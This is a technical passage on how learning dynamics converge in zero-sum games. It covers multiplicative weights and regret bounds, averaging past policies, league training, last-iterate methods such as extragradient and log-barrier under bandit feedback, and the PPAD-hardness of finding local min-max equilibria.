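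Freund and Schapire (1996) proved the result in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* for a learner whose opponent best-responds in every round. No fixed policy could have done better than those best responses, so the opponent's regret is never positive, and the gap is at most the learner's average regret. Because some learning rules make average regret as small as desired, this bound also gives a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem.

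Their argument also applies to the best-responding max player in matching pennies. Its average policy approaches playing heads and tails with equal probability, even though its current policy stays completely exploitable.

### Multiplicative weights

Freund and Schapire's learner uses multiplicative weights. The rule keeps a number for each action, also called a weight, which has nothing to do with the weights of a neural network. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the procedure is:

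1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Play each action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Find the loss that each action would have incurred against the opponent's policy in this round.
4. Multiply each action's weight by e^(−η × loss), then return to step 2.

The number η is the learning rate. Suppose the min player in matching pennies starts with both weights equal to 1 and η = 0.1, and the max player shows heads with probability 0.6. If a match counts as a loss of 1, the min player's expected loss is 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. The new weights are about 0.942 and 0.961, so the probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.495. Fictitious play would have switched to tails at once. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, a survey, describes the rule as a soft version of fictitious play.

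The regret bound follows from tracking the sum of the weights, which starts at n, the number of actions. If the learner's expected loss in a round is h, that round multiplies the sum by at most e^(−ηh + η²/8), by a standard inequality due to Hoeffding. After T rounds with a total expected loss of H, the sum is therefore at most n × e^(−ηH + η²T/8). But the sum can't be smaller than the weight of the best single action, which is e^(−ηL) if that action's total loss is L. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

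regret = H − L ≤ ln(n)/η + ηT/8.

A low learning rate makes the first term large, because the learner takes too long to abandon bad actions. A high rate makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to each round. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) sets η = √(8 ln(n)/T), which makes the terms equal and keeps regret to at most √(T ln(n)/2). The learner has to know T in advance. If it doesn't, it can guess T, then double the guess and restart each time play reaches the guessed length, but this makes the bound somewhat larger.

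When both players have n actions and follow this rule, adding their bounds and dividing by T gives

gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ √(2 ln(n)/T).

To guarantee a gap of 0.01, the players need about 13,900 rounds with 2 actions each and about 138,000 with 1,000 actions each. Multiplying the number of actions by 500 thus makes training only ten times as long, but reducing the gap to 0.001 makes it 100 times as long. These figures assume payoffs between 0 and 1. In matching pennies with payoffs of −1 and 1, the same 13,900 rounds guarantee a gap of only 0.02. If one player best-responds instead of learning, its regret no longer adds to the gap, and a quarter of the rounds is enough, though each round then requires finding a best response.

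The logarithm in the bound can make large games look easier than they are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of distinct deterministic strategies in noughts and crosses above 10⁵⁶⁷. With 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take only about 26 million rounds by the formula, but the learner would have to update 10⁵⁶⁷ weights in each round. Poker programs avoid this by keeping separate totals for each decision in the game. The bound also assumes that a learner finds out what every action would have earned. A learner that sees only the result of its own action must estimate the others, which adds sampling error.

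### The average settles while play keeps moving

If both players in matching pennies start with equal weights, they start at the equilibrium and stay there. Suppose instead that the min player first shows heads with probability 0.75 and the max player with probability 0.5, so their biases start at x = 0.5 and y = 0. The recommended learning rate for 13,900 rounds is 0.02.

The players circle the equilibrium about twenty times, and their path slowly widens. Their biases swing between about −0.5 and 0.5 at the start, and between about −0.74 and 0.74 by the end. By then, the current pair's gap never falls below about 0.7. More training at the same learning rate makes the gap larger.

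Their average policies do well for a simple reason. Take the natural logarithm of the min player's weight for heads divided by its weight for tails. In each round, this number falls by η times the max player's bias. Adding up all the rounds gives

average of y = (starting value − final value) / (ηT).

The starting value is about 1.1, and the final value lies between about −1.9 and 1.9. Since ηT is about 277, the max player's average bias is at most about 0.011. The same calculation gives at most about 0.007 for the min player, and the gap of the average pair is below 0.014. This gap shrinks as T grows as long as the players' weights stay within bounds, even if the players never approach the equilibrium.

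### Averaging neural networks

The proof concerns the average of the past networks' behaviour, and averaging their weights does not produce this. The score is also usually not convex in a network's weights, so the bound for averaged choices doesn't apply to averaged weights. For example, two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, while a network with the average of their weights computes a different function.

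Storing past networks and drawing one at random works, provided that the player keeps the same network until the game ends. Drawing a new one for every move would produce a different policy. A network with a billion weights takes about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing all 13,900 versions would take about 28 terabytes. Storing only a random sample of them saves space but makes the average less exact.

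A developer can also train a network to imitate the mixture, using moves recorded from games the past networks played. Heinrich and colleagues adapted fictitious play to games with many successive moves, and the neural version of their method, fictitious self-play, trains such a network. If the imitator's score against every opponent is within e of the mixture's, its exploitability is at most e higher. But a low error on recorded moves doesn't guarantee that the scores are this close, because a new opponent may steer the game into positions that are rare in the records.

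### Games whose payoffs change

The averaging proof also assumes that the score function stays the same. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) study games whose payoffs change in a repeating cycle, as they might for companies competing in a seasonal market. The equilibrium stays fixed throughout, but the players' average policies can fail to converge to it.

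In one of their examples, restated for our min and max players, the score is xy for time π, then −xy for π/2, then xy again for 3π/2, and then the schedule repeats. The equilibrium is always (0, 0). Two players who learn by gradient descent-ascent in continuous time start at (1, 0) and travel halfway round a circle. They go back a quarter turn when the sign flips, then forward three quarters of a turn when it flips again, returning to the start.

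They pass through one quarter of the circle three times and each other quarter once, so their average position is off-centre, at about (−0.21, 0.21). With choices between −1 and 1, this pair has a gap of 0.42 under either version of the score, and further cycles do not reduce it.

Both players nevertheless have zero regret at the end of each cycle. Regret depends on which score function applied at each moment, but a plain average of the policies doesn't. The proof fails where it replaces the average score of the past policies with the score of the average policy, because there is no longer a single score function.

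Fiez and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with multiplicative weights in matching pennies when the stakes rise, fall and change sign like a sine wave. The players then spend the second half of each cycle exactly retracing the first. If the cycle is short, they never get far from where they started, so a player who starts out favouring heads or tails has a biased average for ever. This bias doesn't show in the players' average payoffs. Fiez and colleagues prove that, in two-player games of this type, each player's average payoff still converges to the average value of the game over a cycle.

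### Training against past opponents

Developers often use past policies as training opponents instead of averaging them at the end. A learner that faces only the latest version of its opponent can forget how to beat earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, repeatedly playing the best response to the latest policy leads from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

Policy-space response oracles (Lanctot et al., 2017) keeps a list of policies for each player. The method plays the listed policies against one another, records the results in a table and computes an equilibrium of the small game that the table defines. Each player then trains a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture and adds that response to its list. In rock-paper-scissors, if both lists start with only rock, the method first adds paper. With only these two policies, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the method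 adds scissors next. The new equilibrium uses all three equally, and no response can beat it.

With exact best responses, this process always reaches an equilibrium in a finite game. At each step, either some player finds a new policy that does better than its current mixture, or no player can improve and the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. The process must end because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to add. In the worst case, though, the method has to add nearly all of them, so the proof gives no useful limit on the running time. The proof also doesn't cover best responses found by training a neural network, because training can miss a better response that exists.

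AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, used a larger variant called a league. Its main agents trained against a collection of current and past agents, including exploiters, which were meant to find weaknesses in the others. No theorem guarantees that such a league converges to equilibrium. Training an agent to beat a given set of opponents is also risky, because a weak policy may be enough to beat them. Czarnecki and colleagues mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for DOTA 2.

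### The spinning-top account

A league might need an enormous number of members if cycles among policies were equally common at every level of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games people enjoy have a more favourable structure, shaped like a spinning top. Its height represents general skill, and its width is the amount of cycling among policies of similar skill. It is narrow at the bottom, where policies lose to almost everything, and wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in cycles. It narrows again towards the strongest policies, where style matters less.

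They prove that very long cycles exist. In many games, the players can make several moves while both results are still possible. Two strategies can use these moves as a code to identify themselves to each other, then steer the game to the result that a prearranged table assigns to that pair. If each player can send n bits this way, about 2ⁿ strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses among themselves, including a single cycle through all of them. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies are weak because they spend their moves on signalling.

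The abstract describes a proof of the spinning-top geometry for a wide class of games, but the theorem proves only that cycles exist. The paper later acknowledges that it does not prove that cycles become rarer near the top. The evidence for that claim is experimental. The researchers generated about 1,000 agents per game by running standard search algorithms at different depths and with different random seeds, and included some agents that tried to lose. They then computed an equilibrium among the agents, removed the agents it used, and repeated the process until none were left. The number removed each time indicates how much cycling there is at that level. In Go on a 3 × 3 board, the groups were largest at intermediate skill and shrank towards both ends, although even the strongest group contained more than one agent. In Blotto, a game about dividing forces among battlefields, the groups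 kept growing towards the top.

This sampling method is unlikely to find a policy designed to exploit a particular strong agent, and such policies have since beaten superhuman Go programs. The experiments are therefore better evidence of performance against ordinary opponents than of performance in the worst case, which is what exploitability measures.

If the account is right, it explains why a limited number of stored opponents may suffice. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this for an idealised game with separate layers of skill, where every policy beats all policies in lower layers and cycles occur only within a layer. The learner keeps a fixed number of policies and repeatedly replaces one with a newcomer that beats them all. A newcomer can't come from a lower layer than any current member, and once the collection contains a complete layer, the next newcomer must come from a higher one.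 The collection must therefore be large enough to hold each layer it passes through. For a learner that starts near the bottom, that includes the widest layer, whose size is hard to determine without searching the whole game.

They also tested the idea on their sampled agents. Each population started with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Populations above a certain size, which depended on the game, reached the strongest agents in almost all experiments. In the Disc game, an artificial game built around cycles, no population size was enough.

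## Update rules that make the current policy converge

A player that relies on averages has to store its past policies or train another network to imitate them. It would be simpler if the current policy itself approached equilibrium. Plain gradient descent-ascent can't do this because it has no damping, so researchers have looked for update rules that add it.

### Looking one step ahead

Extragradient, which Korpelevich published in 1976, uses two slopes per step. Both players first make a trial step of ordinary gradient descent-ascent. They then return to where they were and make the real step, using the slopes at the trial point. For the score xy and steps of size s:

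trial x = x − sy, trial y = y + sx

new x = x − s(trial y), new y = y + s(trial x)

From (1, 0) with s = 0.1, the trial point is (1, 0.1), which is where plain gradient descent-ascent would have stopped. At that point the max player's bias gives the min player a reason to move, so the real step ends at (0.99, 0.1), just inside the starting circle. Substituting the trial values and squaring gives

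(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 − s² + s⁴)(x² + y²).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 − s² + s⁴). With a step size of s = 0.1, the distance halves in about 140 steps, the same number that plain gradient descent-ascent takes to double it. If the step size is larger than 1, the factor exceeds 1 and the players spiral outwards again.

The optimistic gradient method, which Popov published in 1980, saves the second slope by guessing it. It assumes that the slope will change as much in the next step as it did in the last one:

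new x = x − 2sy + s(previous y), new y = y + 2sx − s(previous x).

With s = 0.1 the distance eventually halves about every 137 steps, at half the cost per step.

These halving times depend on the game. Suppose the score is cxy, where c is between 0 and 1. A smaller c flattens the slopes, so c = 0.1 has the same effect as cutting the step size to a tenth, and halving the distance takes about 14,000 steps. The gap still shrinks by a constant factor per step in the long run (linear or geometric convergence), but no single factor works for every c. After a given number of steps T, the gap is largest when c is about 1/(s√T). With a larger c, the players would be closer to equilibrium by then, and with a smaller c, they would have little to gain by deviating. At c = 1/(s√T), players who start at (1, 0) still have a gap of at least 0.6/(s√T).

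A guarantee that covers all these games can thus be no better than order 1/√T, even though convergence is geometric in each game. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that 1/√T is the exact worst-case order for both extragradient and the optimistic gradient method. Optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the latest payoffs twice, has no such guarantee. Its current policy converges geometrically when the equilibrium is unique, but convergence can be arbitrarily slow depending on the game.

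Fasoulakis and colleagues study a version of multiplicative weights with a very large trial step, close to a best response, and a small real step. They prove that its gap also shrinks geometrically when the equilibrium is unique, again with a factor that depends on the game. In their experiments it matched or beat the optimistic gradient method. It does not have low regret, the property that makes average policies approach equilibrium, so a learner's current policy can converge without that property.

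### Pulling towards a reference policy

Regularisation adds friction directly, by penalising each player for moving away from a reference policy. Take (1, 0) as the reference, so that the penalty draws the min player towards always showing heads and the max player towards a fair toss. With a pull of strength m, the min player minimises xy + (m/2)(x − 1)² and the max player maximises xy − (m/2)y². Gradient descent-ascent becomes

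new x = x − s(y + m(x − 1)), new y = y + s(x − my).

Play comes to rest where both slopes vanish, at

x = m²/(1 + m²), y = m/(1 + m²).

For m = 0.1, the resting point is about (0.010, 0.099). Each step multiplies the distance from that point by √((1 − sm)² + s²), which is 0.995 when s is also 0.1, so plain gradient descent-ascent now converges. But the resting point is not an equilibrium of the original game. The gap there is about 0.11, and further training won't reduce it.

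A weaker pull leaves a smaller bias but slows convergence. With m = 0.01, the gap at rest is only about 0.01. However, steps of 0.1 would push the players outwards faster than the pull brings them back. The step size must be below 2m/(1 + m²), or about 0.02, and even with the best step size, the distance takes about 14,000 steps to halve.

One remedy is to keep the pull at a constant strength, chosen for the desired accuracy. Cai and colleagues note that better update rules can then reach a gap of epsilon in about log(1/epsilon)/epsilon steps. But the learner has to know the length of training in advance, and the guarantee covers only the final round. They point out that such a guarantee is easy to get, because any low-regret learner could play for T − 1 rounds and then switch to its average policy in round T. Steadily weakening the pull gives a guarantee for every round, but the best rate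 they list for this approach is T^(−1/4).

A related technique, anchoring, combines a look-ahead step with a pull towards the starting point that fades in proportion to 1/t. It achieves a rate of order 1/T at every round. Fasoulakis and colleagues overlook these anchored methods when they describe 1/√T as the best rate available for all games with limits on the players' choices.

The players can also keep the pull at full strength and move the reference. Once play settles at (0.010, 0.099), they make that point the new reference. The next resting point is about (−0.010, 0.002), with a gap of 0.012, and each further move brings the players about ten times closer to equilibrium. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (Zhang and Stella, 2026) explains that developers then have to decide how strong to make the pull and how often to move the reference. These choices are harder when payoffs are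 unknown or changing.

### Playing the running average

Cai and colleagues showed how to convert guarantees about the average policy into guarantees about the current one. Each player privately runs a low-regret algorithm that proposes a policy in every round. The player then plays the average of all the proposals so far, rather than the latest one. Its current policy is therefore the average policy that the older theorems cover.

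The algorithm still needs the payoffs its actions would have earned against the opponent's latest proposal, which the opponent never plays. It can calculate them because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy. After t rounds, the latest proposal equals t times the current average minus t − 1 times the previous average, and the payoffs combine in the same way. For example, if the opponent's average bias is 0.2 after nine rounds and 0.28 after ten, its tenth proposal had a bias of 10 × 0.28 − 9 × 0.2 = 1.

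When the private algorithm is optimistic multiplicative weights, the current policies have a gap of order log(d)/T at every round, where d is the larger number of actions. The bounds for earlier methods with a 1/T rate grew polynomially with d. Increasing d from 2 to 1,000 multiplies the new bound by only about ten.

The reduction relies on both players following it. If the opponent does not, the payoff calculated in round t can be as large as t, even when actual payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the regret bound no longer applies. The method also requires averaging neural networks in every round instead of once at the end.

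### What each player can see

We have assumed that a player learns the average loss each of its actions would have had against the opponent's policy. In many settings it sees only the loss of the action it took (bandit feedback). It can then estimate the loss of every action by dividing the observed loss by the probability of the action it took and recording zero for the others. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy. An action with probability 0.01 gets an estimate of zero in about 99 rounds out of 100 and a hundred times its actual loss in the remaining one.

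When players neither communicate nor see each other's actions, their average policies can still approach equilibrium at order T^(−1/2). Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Harder Path* that the players' current policies can't approach it that fast.

The proof uses two versions of a small game that resembles matching pennies. In both, the max player's only safe policy is a fair coin toss, but the min player's safe policy depends on a small number e, which is positive in one version and negative in the other. The min player therefore has to find out which version it is playing. Against a fair toss, both of its actions lose 1/2 on average in either version, so it learns nothing about which one it is in. If the max player's probability of heads differs from 1/2 by b, the expected loss of one action differs between the versions by 4be. To tell the versions apart, the min player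 needs the sum of (be)² over all rounds to reach some constant.

If b stayed at 1/2, the min player could detect an e of order T^(−1/2) in T rounds. But the max player's current policy also has to converge, so b must shrink, and this gives the min player less information. If b shrinks like t^(−1/4), the sum of b² grows only like √T, and the smallest e that the min player can detect is of order T^(−1/4). If b shrinks faster, the smallest detectable e is larger.

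This limit applies to the root-mean-square gap, which gives extra weight to large gaps. The limit for the expected gap is T^(−1/3), and a simple scheme reaches it up to logarithmic factors. With probability p, both players explore, using an ordinary low-regret algorithm whose current policy may be bad. Otherwise they play the average policy from past exploration. Exploring adds at most p to the expected gap, and the average policy's error is about 1/√(pT), so the best p is about T^(−1/3). After a million rounds, the players would still explore in one round in a hundred, with a gap that could be as large as 1. They also need a shared random seed so that they explore in the same rounds.

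A guarantee that holds with high probability (at least 1 − delta for a small delta) rules out such regular lapses. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives T^(−1/4) as the fastest possible rate for this kind of guarantee. Until recently, known methods were much slower. The best high-probability rate was T^(−1/8) in 2023, and Cai and colleagues reached T^(−1/5) by adding payoff estimates to their reduction.

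*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) closed the gap. Each player takes steps proportional to t^(−3/4) and is subject to a penalty whose weight shrinks roughly like t^(−1/4). The penalty is a log-barrier, the sum of −log(probability) over the player's actions. It grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, which controls the effect of the noisy estimates. In 2025 the same group tried a weakening penalty based on entropy but could not prove that it converges. The new guarantee holds for all rounds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − delta, and the players need no shared seed. It also extends to games with several successive moves in which players remember what they have seen and done.

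Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, obtain the same rate when players choose from arbitrary bounded convex sets. They apply Cai and colleagues' reduction in phases. Phase t lasts about t³ rounds so that players can estimate the payoffs accurately enough. After t phases, the players have used about t⁴/4 rounds and the gap is of order 1/t, so the gap shrinks as T^(−1/4) in the total number of rounds T. The result isn't directly comparable because their players observe the exact payoff of a mixed policy instead of the payoff of one sampled action.

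Maiti and colleagues also warn about a weaker use of "in expectation", in which only the expected policies form an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, a method that ends up always playing heads in half its runs and always playing tails in the other half would meet this standard, even though every run ends with a completely exploitable policy.

### Seeing the opponent's actions

Hait and colleagues show that if both players also see each other's actions, the current policies can converge at a rate of order T^(−1/2) with high probability. The players know which cell of the payoff table each observation comes from, so they can estimate the table. They keep their policies fixed for a period, solve the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, and then play the solution for a period twice as long.

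Even with the extra information, players may have to make bad choices to find out whether a good-looking pair is an equilibrium. In one of Hait and colleagues' examples, each player has three actions, and the pair (3, 3) has a gap of 2e for some small unknown e. Only the pairs (2, 3) and (3, 2) reveal e, and both have gaps above 1. Mixing in uniform exploration gives a rate of only T^(−1/4). The log-barrier makes players try worse-looking actions less often, but never drop them.

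The bound in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* can be improved in its dependence on the number of actions. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives a high-probability guarantee that is optimal in both the number of rounds and the number of actions, up to logarithmic factors.

The table compares the main rates, setting all constants to 1 and ignoring logarithms.

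| What each player sees | What the guarantee covers | Order of the gap | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of every action | Current policy, with certainty (Cai and colleagues) | 1/T | 10² |
| Its own sampled payoffs | Average policy, with high probability | T^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Its own sampled payoffs, plus a shared seed | Current policy, expected gap (Fiegel and colleagues, 2025) | T^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
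| Its own sampled payoffs | Current policy, with high probability (Fiegel and colleagues, 2026) | T^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| Its own sampled payoffs and the opponent's actions | Current policy, with high probability (Hait and colleagues) | T^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |

The constants can be large. *The Harder Path* gives an explicit bound for a method with a fixed pull, which is about 7T^(−1/4) for two actions per player. Guaranteeing a root-mean-square gap of 0.01 would take about 250 billion rounds, and the guarantee would cover only the last round. The 2026 log-barrier paper does not compute its constants but describes them as likely to be high in theory and reasonable in practice.

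The slow rates matter most when the learners belong to different owners. A developer who trains both players can record both players' actions, so the T^(−1/4) limit doesn't apply.

### Games with many states

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the T^(−1/4) rate to games that move between states. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own payoffs. Unlike in two-timescale learning, neither player has to learn more slowly than the other, and the guarantee covers both players' current policies. It holds with high probability for all rounds and starting states simultaneously. The previous rate under the same conditions was slightly worse than T^(−1/9). With constants set to 1, that rate requires more than 10¹⁸ rounds to reach a gap of 0.01.

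Convergence is difficult because each state's payoffs include the estimated value of the states that follow, and those estimates change during training. Zhang's method freezes the estimates until the players have visited every state at least once, then adjusts them by a small, capped amount. If the estimates are far off, it also weakens the log-barrier more slowly.

The proof requires that play reach every state from every other within a bounded expected time, whatever policies the players use. Chess doesn't satisfy this, because a player can make many positions unreachable by never moving a certain pawn. The bound also gets much worse when distant rewards count for more. If a reward one step later counts for 0.99 of its value instead of 0.9, the number of rounds needed to reach the same gap rises by a factor of 10⁹.

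### Regret matching

Many poker programs use regret matching, which keeps a running total for each action of how much more that action would have earned than the player did. The player then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. The method has no learning rate to tune. Its usual guarantees apply to the average policy. For two popular variants, the current policy fails to converge even in a game with three actions per player.

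One of these variants is predictive, meaning that it adds the latest regrets a second time as a forecast of the next ones. Nguyen and colleagues add only half of them and let the players take turns. They prove that the current policies then converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game, even if the game has several equilibria. They give no rate for this convergence, and their rate of T^(−1/2) applies only to the best pair so far. They also construct a game in which the same rule, from the same starting point, converges when players take turns but keeps a gap bounded away from zero when they move simultaneously. On the score xy, by contrast, taking turns stopped the outward spiral but did not make the players converge.

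Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, analyse a version of regret matching with an extragradient look-ahead. Its effective step size is one divided by the overall size of the accumulated regrets. They prove that this size grows to a finite limit, so the step size also converges, and that the current policies converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game.

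The geometric rate in the title also requires that the equilibrium be unique, that the players already be near it, and that the limiting step size be small enough relative to the payoffs. The last condition is the counterpart of s < 1 for extragradient on xy. Li and Huang tested 216 random games and could determine the limit numerically in 184, all of which met this last condition. The theorems cover games in which each player moves once, and the evidence for poker is experimental. In two small poker games, the growth of the accumulated regrets closely tracked the gap, so developers can monitor training with far fewer best-response calculations.

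### Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics

Zhang and Stella revive an older rule, Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, that converges without a reference policy. An action gains probability in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's current average, and actions that do worse than average gain nothing. All probabilities then shrink by the same factor to keep their sum at 1.

In matching pennies, this means that when x is positive, y rises at rate x(1 − y)², instead of at rate x as under continuous gradient descent-ascent. A max player at y = −0.5 therefore moves back towards the safe policy 2.25 times as fast as it would under gradient descent-ascent, and at y = 0.5 it moves away a quarter as fast. Players lose old biases faster than they build new ones, so the circle shrinks. The effect fades near the equilibrium, where both factors approach 1, so the distance to equilibrium eventually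 shrinks like 1/t, where t is time, instead of geometrically.

Noisy payoff estimates cause a lasting error even if they are right on average. A bad action will sometimes look better than average and gain probability, and the opposite mistake doesn't cancel this because the rule ignores how far an action falls below average. Zhang and Stella prove that the policies almost surely settle in a neighbourhood of the equilibria whose size depends on the noise. Their bound on the sum of squared incentives to deviate is proportional to the noise's standard deviation, so the gap itself may remain as large as the order of the square root of that standard deviation. An advantage of the rule is that it has no reference to reset when the game changes. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with continuously changing payoffs, it stayed closer to equilibrium than a method with a moving reference.

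### Convergence without the right shape

All these guarantees depend on convex-concave structure. Matrix games have this structure because the average score is linear in each player's probabilities. In Zhang's games, the total reward is not convex-concave, but the game within each state is once the values of later states are fixed.

Without this structure, the current policy can converge to a point far from equilibrium. For example, looking ahead doesn't prevent this in the earlier game with the score (x − y)². Players who start at x = 0.4 and y = 0.9 and use extragradient still converge to (1, 1), where the gap is 1.

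## Why the guarantees stop short of neural networks

A network's behaviour is a complicated nonlinear function of its weights, so the score is rarely convex in one player's weights and concave in the other's. Without this structure, even extragradient can stop far from equilibrium, as it did in the game with the score (x − y)², where each player controls only a single number.

### A chase without an equilibrium

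Let x and y now lie in the wider range from −1 to 1. The min player always does best by matching the max player's number, which brings the score to 0. But the max player can then raise the score by at least 1 by moving to the farther end of the range. So no pair of single choices is an equilibrium.

No pair of strategies is even close to an equilibrium. The max player's best response to x scores (1 + |x|)², and the min player's best response always brings the score to 0. The gap between these scores is at least 1, so one player or the other can always gain 1/2 or more by switching strategies.

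As in the narrower game, randomising solves the problem. If the max player picks −1 or 1 by a fair coin toss, the average score is

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1,

and the min player's best response is x = 0. Against x = 0 the score is y², so the max player can't do better than 1, which it gets at either end. This is the game's only equilibrium, and its value is 1. The min player can play its part with a single number, but the max player can't.

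Gradient descent-ascent moves a single pair (x, y), and no single pair is an equilibrium here. The score's slope is 2(x − y) for the min player, who steps down it, and −2(x − y) for the max player, who steps up. Both players therefore take the same step, and the distance between them stays constant until one reaches a limit. From x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, with steps of size 0.1, each moves up by 0.06 per step. After nine steps, the max player is stuck at 1 and the min player is at 0.74. The min player then covers a fifth of the remaining distance in every step, and the pair converges to (1, 1).

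Both slopes are zero at (1, 1), so training stops and the score, policies and weights no longer change. Yet the max player could gain 4 by jumping to −1, and its current score of 0 is the lowest possible in the game. If noise then pushes the max player down to 0.99, the chase resumes in the other direction, and about 1,000 steps later the players come to rest near (−1, −1), where the max player is just as badly off.

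With many variables, it is hard even to determine whether an equilibrium exists. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that deciding whether a smooth score has an epsilon-equilibrium is NP-hard, even if epsilon stays fixed as the game grows. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also quickly solve thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

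### Local equilibrium

Since an equilibrium may not exist, researchers often settle for a pair that neither player can improve by a small move. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a local equilibrium with accuracy epsilon and radius r if

f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) + epsilon for every allowed x within r of x\*, and

f(x\*, y\*) ≥ f(x\*, y) − epsilon for every allowed y within r of y\*.

At (1, 1) in the chasing game, the max player gains r² by moving a distance r, and the min player gains nothing. The pair is therefore a local equilibrium whenever r² is at most epsilon. With an epsilon of 0.01, the pair qualifies for every radius up to 0.1, although the max player could gain 400 times epsilon by moving a distance of 2.

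The definition is stricter when the radius r is larger. Let G be the maximum steepness of the score and L the maximum rate at which its slopes change. If r is below epsilon/G, no move within the radius can change the score by more than epsilon, so every pair qualifies. If r is below √(2 epsilon/L), at least one local equilibrium must exist. If r is large enough to cover the whole set of choices, a local equilibrium is the same as an ordinary epsilon-equilibrium, which may not exist. In the chasing game with epsilon = 0.01, epsilon/G is about 0.002 and √(2 epsilon/L) is about 0.07.

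The existence proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has at least one fixed point, a point that it maps to itself. One step of gradient descent-ascent, with players stopping at their limits, is such a map. At its fixed point, neither player can improve by following its slope. Within radius r, the curvature of the score can add at most Lr²/2 to a player's gain, which is less than epsilon.

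### Problems with a solution that nobody can find

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no efficient way to find it. Computer scientists group such problems in a class called PPAD, defined by a puzzle about following a line.

One search problem has 2ⁿ points, each with at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. There are too many arrows to list, but two short programs compute the points just after and just before any given point. One known point has an arrow out and none in. The line that starts there must end somewhere, because there are finitely many points and the line can't run back into itself. The task is to find that end, or the end of any other line. Following the arrows works, but it could take nearly 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 100.

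PPAD contains every search problem that an efficient program can translate into this puzzle. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, where the players' payoffs need not sum to zero, is PPAD-complete. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would give one for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has ruled it out.

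### How hard it is to find a local equilibrium

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-complete in the range of radii where one must exist. Their proof requires joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits the other's, such as a requirement that x and y stay within 0.01 of each other. The problem remains hard even when the score lies between −1 and 1 and G, L, 1/epsilon and 1/r grow only polynomially with the number of variables.

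They also proved a lower bound that does not depend on any belief about PPAD. Gradient methods use only measurements of the score's value and slopes at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of measurements any such algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, gave a much simpler proof, and it helps to explain the difficulty. Attach an arrow A(z) to every point z of a cube, and look for a point where the arrow is zero or only pushes against the walls. This is PPAD-hard even if the arrows change linearly from place to place. Now let the score be

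f(x, y) = (y − x) · A(x),

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, and require x and y to stay close together. The max player's slope is A(x). The min player's slope is −A(x) plus a term that is small because y − x is small. Since one player steps up and the other steps down, both move along A(x). The pair travels through the cube together, following the arrows, and can rest only near a solution of the hard problem.

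The joint constraint is essential here. This score is linear, and therefore concave, in y, and Bernasconi and colleagues note that many efficient algorithms exist for scores that are concave in the max player's choice when each player has its own fixed set of options. Two networks in training seldom limit each other's weights, so the results for joint constraints left open the more relevant case of separate constraints.

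In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026), Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled the question by proving that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if each player simply chooses a point in its own cube. In this setting, no rule keeps x and y together, and the score can't give both players a reason to stay together. Their interests are opposed, so if one gains from imitating the other, the other gains from moving away, as in the chasing game.

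The proof builds the score from a logical circuit. A node of the circuit is on if the players' choices for that node are far apart, and off if they are close. If the players stay close at a node that should be on, their position there solves an embedded copy of the arrow problem. Every local equilibrium therefore yields either a consistent setting of the circuit or a solution to the arrow problem, and both are PPAD-hard to find.

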